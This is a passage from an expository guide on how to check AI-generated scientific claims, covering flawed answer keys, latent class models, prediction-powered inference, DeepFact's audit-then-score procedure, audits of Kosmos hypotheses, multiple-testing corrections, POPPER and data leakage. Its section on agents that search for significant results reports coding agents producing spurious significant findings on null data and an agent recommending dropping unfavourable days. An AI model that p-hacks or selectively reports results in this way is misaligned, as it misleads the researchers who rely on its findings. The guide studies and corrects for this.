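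Accuracy also varied by type of study and group of respondents. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, though similar to those for pooled expert predictions. GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican respondents than for others. All 70 experiments in the main archive were American surveys, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work in other countries or for behaviour outside a questionnaire.

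### The fields compared

The table lists the references from this section and from the physical sciences, with the approximate delay between a prediction and a usable reference.

| Field | Usual reference | How far it can be off | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves | A planted signal | Usually known well, but the 2010 test used an outdated formula and a wrong sign | None for the team that planted it; six months for the analysts in 2010 |
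| Weather | ERA5 or weather stations | AI forecast errors in India were 15–45% larger against stations than against ERA5 | Hours for stations, days for ERA5 |
| Materials | A structure fitted to an X-ray pattern | Ordered and disordered forms can look the same | Hours to days once the sample exists |
| Protein structure | A model fitted to an electron density map | Two crystals of one protein differ by a median of 0.3 ångströms per central atom | Months to years |
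| Gene perturbation | Average RNA profile of the changed cells | Depends on the number of cells; a replicate shows how much | Weeks to months |
| Medicine, tissue diagnosis | Expert panel reading a biopsy | Pathologists differed from the panel in 25% of readings, and in 52% for atypia | Days to weeks |
| Medicine, screening | Later cancers or deaths | Two years of follow-up misses slow-growing cancers | Two years for interval cancers, a decade or more for deaths |
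| Social science | A new study of the same question | About half of papers replicated, with a median correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.25 | Weeks for a survey, years for some field studies |

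## Scoring a system when the reference contains errors

Pathologists often disagree about the same biopsy, and many published findings don't replicate, so an answer key built from diagnoses or published findings contains wrong answers. A system scored against that key loses marks for some correct answers and gains marks for some wrong ones. How much this raises or lowers its score depends on how often the key is wrong and whether the system makes the same mistakes.

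### How errors in the reference change a score

For a yes-or-no question, sensitivity is the share of real positives that a test marks positive, and specificity is the share of real negatives that it marks negative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plots of land are farmed, a prevalence of 20%. The reference labels come from a person who classifies the plots from aerial photographs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

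| | Labeller marks as farmed | Labeller marks as not farmed |
|---|---|---|
| Farmed | 180 | 20 |
| Not farmed | 40 | 760 |

A perfect system agrees with the key on 180 of the 220 plots it lists as farmed, so the system's apparent sensitivity is 82%. It agrees on 760 of the other 780, so its apparent specificity is 97%. Both figures are below 100% only because the key contains errors.

The calculation for an imperfect system needs an assumption about how its errors relate to those of the reference. The simplest is that the two make errors independently among farmed plots, and likewise among unfarmed ones. Let p be the prevalence, s and t the system's true sensitivity and specificity, and a and b those of the reference. The system and the reference both mark a plot as farmed when both are right about a farmed plot, which has probability psa, or when both are wrong about an unfarmed one, which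 has probability (1 − p)(1 − t)(1 − b). Dividing the sum of these probabilities by the share of plots that the reference marks as farmed gives the apparent sensitivity. The same reasoning gives the apparent specificity.

Apparent sensitivity = [psa + (1 − p)(1 − t)(1 − b)] / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − p)tb + p(1 − s)(1 − a)] / [(1 − p)b + p(1 − a)]

*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives these formulas for medical tests and shows that, if the errors are independent and the system is better than guessing, apparent sensitivity and specificity can't exceed the true values. The reference's false positives lower apparent sensitivity, so the loss is worst when the condition is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 plots were farmed, the labeller would mark 18 of them and 49 unfarmed plots as farmed,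 and a perfect system would have an apparent sensitivity of 27% (18 of 67).

A checker who knows the reference's error rates can reverse the calculation. In any group of plots that the system gave the same answer, the number truly farmed is the number the labeller marked as farmed minus 5% of the group, all divided by 0.85 (0.90 + 0.95 − 1). The perfect system calls 200 plots farmed and the labeller agrees on 180, so the corrected number is (180 − 10) / 0.85 = 200, and all the system's "farmed" answers count as correct. This correction also assumes that the errors are independent.

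### Shared errors

A system that copies the labeller's every answer, including the mistakes, scores 100% on both measures.

| System | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 82%, 97% |
| As good as the labeller, independent errors | 90%, 95% | 75%, 93% |
| Copies the labeller | 90%, 95% | 100%, 100% |

Subtil and colleagues handle such cases by adding a term for the covariance of the errors, which measures how much they tend to occur together. For the copying system, this term raises the apparent sensitivity from 75% to 100%.

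On yes-or-no questions, the system disagrees with the key wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements is the system's errors plus the key's errors, minus twice the errors they share. The key above has 60 errors, so a perfect system disagrees with it 60 times. A system with 60 errors, 35 of them shared with the key, disagrees 60 + 60 − 70 = 50 times, so it scores higher than the perfect system. This happens whenever a system shares more than half of its errors with the key.

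Errors in the reference matter little while a system is much worse than the labellers, because most disagreements are the system's errors. Once the system makes fewer mistakes than the labellers, most disagreements are errors in the reference. Correcting a system's error raises its score if the reference is right, but lowers it if the reference contains the same error. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will therefore tend to keep the shared errors. Learned systems pick up such errors easily when their training labels come from the same people, instruments or maps as the test labels, as with the weather models trained and scored on ERA5.

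Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, cite a 1971 study of lung disease as an example of how computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when the physician's diagnosis counts as correct.

### Panels and second opinions

Taking a majority vote among several labellers can make the reference more accurate, but it helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. If half of each labeller's errors instead come from photographs that mislead everyone, the majority is right only about 94% of the time, and adding more labellers cannot raise that above 95%.

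Combining two references by a fixed rule also helps only partly. If a plot counts as farmed only when two independent labellers both say so, the perfect system's apparent sensitivity rises from 82% to 99%, but its apparent specificity falls from 97% to 95%. If one labeller's vote is enough, apparent sensitivity falls to 72% and apparent specificity rises to almost 100%. The better rule depends on which kind of error matters more.

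To save effort, many teams ask a panel to settle only the cases where the system and the reference disagree, and then correct the reference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against this in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people and disagree on 9. A trustworthy third test shows that the new one is right for 8 of those 9. If the team corrects the reference, the new test appears to catch 45 of 46 people with the condition, a sensitivity of 98%. But both tests had missed the same 6 people, and both had wrongly marked one healthy person as positive. The new test actually caught 44 of 51, or 86%.

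Rechecking only the cases where the two tests disagree can raise their measured agreement but never lower it. The FDA notes that even a coin flip used as the third test would improve the apparent result. The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreed cases too. Both tests called 171 people negative, and rechecking a random third of them would find, on average, two of the six missed cases. Multiplying by three gives an estimate of the total, but a rough one because the numbers are so small. The FDA also recommends that a panel set its criteria without using the new test's results, and preferably before anyone collects specimens.

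### Latent class models

When no trustworthy third test is available, a latent class model can treat the true answer as hidden and estimate it, along with each test's error rates, from the pattern of agreement between the tests. Hui and Walter showed how to do this with two tests and two populations with different rates of the condition.

The method uses four counts from each population: both tests positive, both negative, and the two ways to disagree. Each population's total is fixed, so three of its counts are free to vary, and two populations give six independent counts. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and each population's prevalence. The resulting six equations usually have two solutions, because swapping "ill" and "healthy" throughout fits the counts equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the tests are better than guessing.

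Hui and Walter's example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

The model estimates from these counts that 2.7% of the people in the school sample and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had the disease. It also estimates that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. In another study, which used both tests on 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had confirmed, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. These results agree well with the model's estimates, but they don't check the false positive rates.

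*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* sets out the three assumptions the model needs, for a study of animal tests. The prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors must be independent given the true state. Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is less certain in their own example, because both skin tests measure the body's reaction to the same kind of protein.

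When errors are correlated, the model counts shared errors as correct answers. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and half of each test's errors are shared. In populations with prevalences of 20% and 50%, the model would estimate the sensitivity at about 95% and the specificity at about 97.5%, half the true error rates. If the tests shared all their errors, they would never disagree, and the model would estimate that both were perfect. The poor estimates would not show up as a poor fit, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly even when the assumptions are false.

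Data from more populations can help account for correlated errors. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* compares two tests for the virus that causes COVID-19 in three populations, which gives nine independent numbers for estimating seven unknowns. The model can therefore include two more terms that describe correlated errors. But the FDA cautions that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different error rates, so it recommends reporting results from several models. Two language models trained on much the same literature are poorly suited to this method because they have probably learned many of the same mistakes.

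### Prediction-powered inference

A checker with a small set of trustworthy labels can measure a system's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a few trusted labels with many predictions to estimate a quantity such as an average. For an average, they take the system's average prediction over the large sample and subtract the average amount by which its predictions exceed the trusted labels in the small labeled sample.

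Suppose a system classifies 100,000 plots and labels 26% of them as farmed. Surveyors visit 400 of the plots at random and find that the system wrongly labeled 24 as farmed and missed 8 that were farmed. It therefore overcounts farmed plots by 16 in 400, or 4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 26% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

The standard error has one part for each sample:

√(variance of the errors / 400 + variance of the predictions / 100,000)

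A false positive counts as +1, a miss as −1 and a correct prediction as 0, so the variance of the errors is 32/400 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The variance of the predictions is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The standard error is therefore √(0.000196 + 0.000002), or about 1.4 percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the predictions as true | 26% | 25.7–26.3% |
| Use only the 400 visits, 92 of which found farmed plots | 23% | 18.9–27.1% |
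| Prediction-powered inference | 22% | 19.2–24.8% |

The first interval is narrow but doesn't account for the system's errors. The surveyors would need to visit about 900 plots to match the third interval using visits alone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar savings on real data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labelled images with the method and 449 without it. To show that chemical modifications of proteins are more common in disordered regions, they needed 316 labels with AlphaFold's predictions and 799 without. The saving was smaller in a study of gene expression, which needed 764 labels with the method and 900 without. In every application, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer.

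The method assumes nothing about the system's accuracy, but the visited plots must be a random sample of the same land, and the system must not have trained on them. A bad system can make the interval wider than the visits alone would. According to *PPI++* (2023), a weight chosen from the data avoids this by moving the estimate towards the labels when the predictions are poor. Checkers should look at what the weight multiplies. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the method to surveys answered by language models, describes a version in which it multiplies the correction. In that version, a weight of one half would remove only half of the overshoot and give 24% in the example above.

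The trusted labels also have to be right. If the surveyors made errors at the same rates as the photograph labeller, a true share of 20% would come out as 22% on average, and visiting more plots would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The method corrects an average, such as a system's overall accuracy, but doesn't show which individual answers are wrong.

### DeepFact and audit-then-score

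The remedies so far require a few reliable labels or several independent tests. Both are hard to get for the long reports that AI research agents write, where checking one claim against the literature can take hours. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists check such claims, then tried to improve the answer key by letting AI systems challenge it.

The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper on the subject. They wrote the research questions and picked the reports they felt most confident checking. The team hid some claims whose answers it already knew among the others. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly.

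The team then used a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. The experts' own labels form the first version of the answer key.
2. An AI agent, the challenger, checks each claim and gives a verdict with reasons.
3. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits the verdict and its evidence as a challenge.
4. An auditor, in this study the human expert, compares the two cases and accepts the challenge only if its evidence is stronger.
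5. Accepted challenges change the key, and the challenger gets its score against the new version.

The experts did one round unaided, then three rounds of auditing, each with a stronger agent than the last. They knew that both they and the agents could be wrong, but they didn't know how good each agent was. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to about 80%, then 86%, then 90.9%. The unaided round took 65.5% of their time, more than the three audits combined.

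The test set contained 143 known answers. For 120 of them, the team took a real sentence from a report and added an error, for instance by swapping two citations, changing "one per 1,000" to "one in every 300" or deleting a caveat. Checking these was much easier than checking an open-ended claim, because the team only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. The other 23 were narrow claims with a citation. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported each one. The experts later saw how the team had made the items and accepted 99.3% of the answers.

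The percentages are harder to interpret because 120 of the 143 claims were planted errors and only 23 were supported. Somebody who marked every claim as unsupported would get 84% right, well above the unaided experts and only seven points below the final figure. The experts got about 56 claims wrong at first, so even if those included all 23 supported claims, they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. This is good evidence that specialists overlook errors in such reports, but weaker evidence about their accuracy on ordinary claims, because most of those are supported and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

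A persuasive but wrong challenge could corrupt the key. Huang and colleagues found that a wrong agent talked an expert out of a correct answer on 2.8% of the known claims, or about 4 of 143. This could happen only on the 23 or so claims where the expert was right and the agent was wrong, and the experts gave way on roughly one in six of those. They also accepted about 32 of the 40 corrections they needed. The exchange clearly improved the key overall, though 23 cases are too few to estimate the rate of bad changes precisely.

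These agents were also trying to get the answer right. The study didn't test agents built to argue well, which developers have a reason to build if their score rises with every accepted challenge. Huang and colleagues propose to keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden claims and to have experts recheck the key once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. They also tried accepting a change only when a human and an AI auditor both agreed, which raised accuracy slightly in the second audit round and lowered it slightly in the third.

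Errors that the expert and the agent share are harder to catch because the procedure sends only disagreements to the auditor, a weakness that the FDA describes. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the known claims, and none of those labels improved. A later challenger may expose such an error, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly AI auditors for future updates, which makes shared errors more likely if the auditor and the challenger resemble each other.

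The same weakness affects some of the scores that the DeepFact-Eval team reports for its checking agent. On SciFact, an older benchmark of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the benchmark's labels on 29 of 188 items, an accuracy of 84.6%. The team reviewed those 29 items, but not the 159 on which the agent and the labels agreed, and raised the estimate to 94.7%. In 12 of the 29, the benchmark's evidence didn't support its label, which shows that the label was poorly justified but not that DeepFact-Eval was right.

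On the team's own benchmark, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and the best rival scored 69.1%. DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably real, since no rival beat it on the hidden claims either. The size of the lead is less certain, because the benchmark's answer key was based partly on DeepFact-Eval's own challenges.

Auditing a random sample of the agreed claims would show how many shared errors remain, and the experts could probably make time for it by auditing fewer disagreements. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing only three-quarters of the disagreements, the final accuracy was 89.5%, 1.4 points lower than when all were audited.

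## Testing a claim against existing data

A checker can test many of an AI scientist's claims without a laboratory, using data that have already been published. The test has six steps, and the checker should finish the first four before looking at the result, as in a preregistered study.

1. State the claim so that it can fail, including the population, the direction and the smallest effect that would count.
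2. Choose a statistic that measures that effect.
3. Build a null model that keeps everything about the data except the claimed effect.
4. Set a threshold that allows for the number of claims under test, and calculate whether the data are large enough to reach it.
5. Run the test on held-out data.
6. Report the claim as supported, contradicted or not tested.

Data contradict a claim only if they rule out an effect of the claimed size. Suppose a system claims a correlation of at least 0.3, and 100 new samples give 0.02. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.22, so the data contradict the claim. With ten samples, the interval would run from about −0.62 to 0.64, which includes 0.3, so the report should list the claim as "not tested".

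### Three hypotheses from Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI scientist built by Edison Scientific. According to the company's *Announcing Kosmos*, one run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of analysis code, and 79.4% of its conclusions are accurate. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) audited three hypotheses that Kosmos proposed in radiation biology. The audit rebuilt the analysis behind each hypothesis and compared the result with what random genes would give.

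| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53 | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns one group of genes down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not significant |
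| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns another group up | The same 16 lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% | Plausible but uncertain |

The protein p53 switches on protective genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. To test the DNA-repair claim, Nusrat and Nusrat scored each cell line by the average activity of five DNA damage response genes before irradiation. They compared this score with the average rise in nine p53 target genes six hours after irradiation, using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which depends only on the order of the lines. They repeated the calculation with 10,000 random sets of five genes. Since 75.6% of the random sets gave a correlation at least as far from zero as the original set did, the p-value is 0.756.

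### What four cell lines can show

Four cell lines have 24 possible orders. If the score had nothing to do with the p53 response, each order would be equally likely, and 18 of the 24 (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. The random gene sets produced almost exactly the same percentage.

Only two of the 24 possible orders give a perfect match or a perfect reversal, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in an exact test is 2/24, or 0.083. No result from these four lines could have met the auditors' threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test would be fair if Kosmos had predicted a positive correlation. A perfect match would then give a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, but swapping two neighbouring lines would raise it to 4/24, or 0.17.

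The observed correlation goes slightly against Kosmos's claim, but four lines are too few to tell whether there is a real relation. Nusrat and Nusrat's own checklist includes the verdict "inconclusive", which fits this claim better than "false". Before running a test, a checker can calculate that it needs about 14 lines for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7, and about 29 for a correlation of 0.5.

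### How a search changes the verdict on CDO1

The evidence for CDO1 looks much stronger, because only about 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. The p-value of 0.0039 is the right figure if Kosmos picked CDO1 before looking at the correlations. If Kosmos scanned many genes and reported the one that stood out, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of them would do this well by luck.

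| Genes searched | Expected number that match CDO1 by luck | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 39 | Almost 100% |

These chances assume that genes vary independently, but many vary together, so the true chances are somewhat lower. Assuming independence, the chance for CDO1 stays below 0.05 only if Kosmos considered no more than 13 genes, and the audit doesn't report how many it considered. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that papers on metabolism and stress may have led Kosmos to CDO1, in which case it would have searched fewer genes. After a search of 10,000 genes, a correlation across 16 lines would have to reach about 0.89 to meet the 0.05 threshold.

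Cancer subtype could also explain the correlation. Kosmos linked the induced genes to the basal-like subtype of breast cancer. Any gene that is more active in basal-like cells would tend to correlate with their response to radiation, whether or not it influences that response.

Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos. If CDO1 stood out by luck in Kosmos's analysis, it would stand out again in theirs. A second panel of irradiated breast cancer cell lines would provide an independent test. The checker could then fairly use a significance threshold of 0.05, because only one gene would be tested.

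### Choosing the null model

The concordance index for the prostate cancer signature is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapsed first. Guessing gives 0.5. The signature's index was 0.613, higher than all but 1.66% of 5,000 random 12-gene signatures. The auditors also checked the hazard ratio, which measures how much the risk of relapse rises with the score. It was 2.46, with an ordinary p-value of 0.007, but 37% of the random signatures had an effect at least as large, so the auditors called the signature uncertain.

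The hazard ratio is a poor statistic for this comparison because it gives the change in risk for each one-unit rise in the score, so it depends on the score's scale. Nusrat and Nusrat don't mention putting the scores on a common scale. A random signature whose score barely differs between patients can have a large hazard ratio and still be poor at separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The concordance index is fairer because it depends only on the order of the scores.

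The ordinary p-value of 0.007 comes from a null model in which the score has no relation to relapse. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) showed in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* that this null model can be too easy to reject. Three signatures unrelated to cancer, including one for laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice, all predicted survival in 295 breast cancer patients. More than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes were significant by the ordinary test. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random ones of the same size.

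The explanation was cell growth. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and 58% of the genes that Venet and colleagues examined varied with a marker of cell division. An average of many genes therefore partly measures growth, even if researchers meant it to measure something else.

A checker can build the null model by shuffling the patients' outcomes, which tests whether a signature is related to outcome at all, or by drawing random genes, which tests whether it does better than other genes. The choice can change the result. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* compared methods that apply these two kinds of test to whole sets of genes. Some methods of the first kind often found every set significant, and several of the second kind often found none.

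Random genes aren't a perfect comparison either. *Gene Set Analysis* reports the objection that this null model ignores correlations between the genes in a set. Genes in one pathway rise and fall together, so their average varies more between patients than an average of unrelated genes, and the set can look special for that reason alone. A stricter null model would draw random sets whose genes are about as correlated as those in the real set.

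Neither null model corrects for fitting the signature to the same patients. If Kosmos chose its 12 genes because they predicted relapse in these 248 men, they would beat random genes even if none of them had a real link to relapse. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* describes signatures that a program had optimised on one group of patients. These signatures had hazard ratios of over 20 in that group but no predictive value in other groups.

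Even several groups of patients may not be enough to confirm a claim if the search that produced it was large. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports generating more than five million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 predicted outcome in each of three groups of patients, but none predicted it in a fourth after correction for the number of tests.

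### Base rates and corrections for many tests

Suppose an AI scientist proposes 500 hypotheses, of which 25 are true (a base rate of 5%). The test detects 80% of true effects (its power), and the significance threshold is 0.05. About 20 true hypotheses pass, along with about 24 of the 475 false ones. More than half of the hypotheses that pass are therefore false, even though the team ran every test properly.

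The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/500. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no bigger than its rank times 0.05/500. That result and all those with smaller p-values pass. The table shows roughly how many of the 500 hypotheses would pass under each rule.

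| Rule | Threshold | True hypotheses that pass, out of 25 | False ones that pass, out of 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 20 | 24 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | About 0.0008 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.05 |

Both corrections remove nearly all the false results but also lose most of the true ones, which more data would recover. With twice as many samples in each test, Benjamini–Hochberg would pass about 20 true hypotheses and one false one. Bonferroni suits a claim that someone will act on directly, while controlling the false discovery rate is more useful for choosing which leads to follow up.

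Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but an AI scientist proposes one hypothesis after another. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a system for this case based on LORD, a rule in which every test uses up some of the permitted error and every discovery restores some. In Sargsyan's illustration, the first threshold is 0.00027 and a p-value of 0.00009 passes. That raises the next threshold to 0.00247, but the next p-value is 0.048 and fails. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41%, and Sargsyan's system kept it near 1%.

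LORD's guarantee requires the p-value of a false hypothesis to be independent of earlier decisions. An AI scientist can break this condition if it sees one result before choosing its next hypothesis and keeps testing on the same held-out data. Sargsyan therefore gives each hypothesis its own slice of the data, fixed in advance. With 500 hypotheses, each would get only a five-hundredth of the held-out samples.

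### Agents that search for a significant result

A correction for multiple tests works only if the checker knows how many analyses the system tried. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected their p-values, but this didn't fix the problem, because what they had seen in the data also influenced which tests they corrected for.

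People can steer an agent towards the same outcome. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes company staff who asked an agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. In some sessions the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavourable readings.

An agent's search is hard to reconstruct from its report, but a checker can run the agent again. Gunsilius and colleagues run the code for the agent's chosen analysis on many random subsamples of the data. They separate the subsamples that give a p-value at least as small as the reported one from the rest. Then they give the agent its original prompt with subsamples from each group and count how often it picks the same analysis.

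Suppose the agent reported p = 0.03, and it picks the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 25% of the others. The corrected p-value is:

(0.03 × 0.60) / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.25) = 0.07

In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%. The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that nobody changed the prompt after seeing results. It also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to repeat its whole analysis many times.

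Committing to an analysis before the data arrive is simpler. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments with no real effect. When the models could try ten analyses on the complete data, they reported an effect in 9.6–12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. When they had to commit to each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%. The researchers then ran those same analyses on the complete data and picked the most significant result, and the rate rose to 8.8–12.1%.

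### E-values and POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that can keep adding tests while still limiting the risk of a false positive. One AI agent derives a testable consequence of a hypothesis and designs a test of it. Another agent runs the analysis and returns a p-value. The cycle repeats until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out. Accepting the hypothesis as soon as one p-value was significant would be unsafe, because five independent tests at a threshold of 0.1 have a 41% chance of producing at least one false positive.

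POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the null model is true. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null model at fair odds. If a gambler stakes all the winnings on each next bet, the total is the product of the payouts. If the null model is true, no rule for when to stop can raise the expected total above one dollar, so the total can reach ten dollars at most 10% of the time. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) names Ville's inequality as the theorem that extends this limit to every point in the sequence. POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the product of the e-values reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate, so the threshold is 10 when α = 0.1.

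The conversion formula is *e* = κ*p*^(κ−1), where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1. The published example tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2 (IL-2). It fits κ = 1/2, which gives *e* = 1/(2√*p*).

| What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70 protein binds to proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 activity correlates with IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
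| Genetic variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the IL-2 pathway | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare ZAP70 variants go with differences in immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The published total can be reproduced only by counting the test that gave no result as 0.5, the same as a p-value of 1. A weak test therefore lowers the total, which discourages the agent from simply adding more tests. Because the agent may stop at any time, a single test must reach p = 0.0025 to pass alone, although three results of 0.05 in a row would pass together.

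To measure false positives, Huang, Jin and colleagues shuffled columns of the data so that no real relations remained. The limit on the false positive rate was 10%. They used three sets of hypotheses. One, DiscoveryBench, comes from published research in several fields, and the other two concern genes that may regulate the immune signals IL-2 and interferon-gamma, respectively.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
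|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Using Claude Sonnet 3.5, POPPER kept its false positive rate close to the limit and accepted 58–64% of the hypotheses that the team counted as true. The false positive rate on the IL-2 hypotheses rose to 78% with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

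The guarantee depends on three assumptions, one of which is that if the main hypothesis is false, every consequence under test is false too. POPPER uses a language model to check this relevance condition, but the ZAP70 example shows how the condition can fail. Immune cells contain both ZAP70 and the IL-2 pathway, so tissues with more immune cells will have more of both, even if neither affects the other. Shuffling a column destroys these misleading correlations along with the real ones, so the rates in the table don't show how often misleading correlations would lead POPPER to accept a false hypothesis.

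The agents must also choose each test without having seen its data. POPPER shows the agent that designs the tests only the names and descriptions of the tables. But a language model may have been trained on published results from the same public datasets. Finally, the decision to stop testing must depend only on the evidence so far.

Even when all three assumptions hold, POPPER limits the chance of error for only one hypothesis at a time. If it is applied to the 500 hypotheses above with α = 0.1 and a power of 60%, about 15 true hypotheses and 48 false ones pass. For this reason, Huang, Jin and colleagues warn against treating accepted hypotheses as true discoveries. They suggest dividing α by the number of hypotheses or using a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that works with e-values.

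### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model during training or selection. Sargsyan points out that correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a p-value computed from leaked data. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) surveyed 17 fields and found errors affecting 329 papers. They also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. Every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older method, had leakage. Once they fixed the leakage, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

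Related examples can leak between training and test sets just as identical ones can, which is why the team mapping Maine kept each patch of land whole when splitting its data. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) measured this effect for a model of solar cells, using the same test cells and the same amount of training data each time. The average error fell by 0.215 percentage points when the training set included other cells from the same publications, and by 0.106 points when it included cells from the same institutions. The model never saw the names of the publications or institutions, so it had probably learned the practices of particular laboratories. The remedy is to keep all the data from one source in either the training set or the test set.

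The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on the claim. In *Refnd* (2026), models that predicted how well short proteins kill microbes looked strong on randomly chosen test proteins. When the researchers kept each family of related proteins entirely in one set, the correlation between prediction and measurement fell to about 0.51. The lower figure is the relevant one for a chemist designing a new kind of protein. For claims about the future, the test data should come from a later period than the training data.

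Leakage can also occur when a team tries many models and keeps the one with the best test score, because the test data then influence the choice. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured this effect across a large collection of datasets. Such selection raised AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, by 0.013 to 0.045. An increase that small is easy to overlook, but it can change which of two similar models scores higher.

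Severe leakage is easier to spot. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, almost no confusion between categories, and training and test scores that rise together as signs of it. These signs justify inspecting the train-test split, but they don't prove leakage, because an easy task can produce the same results.

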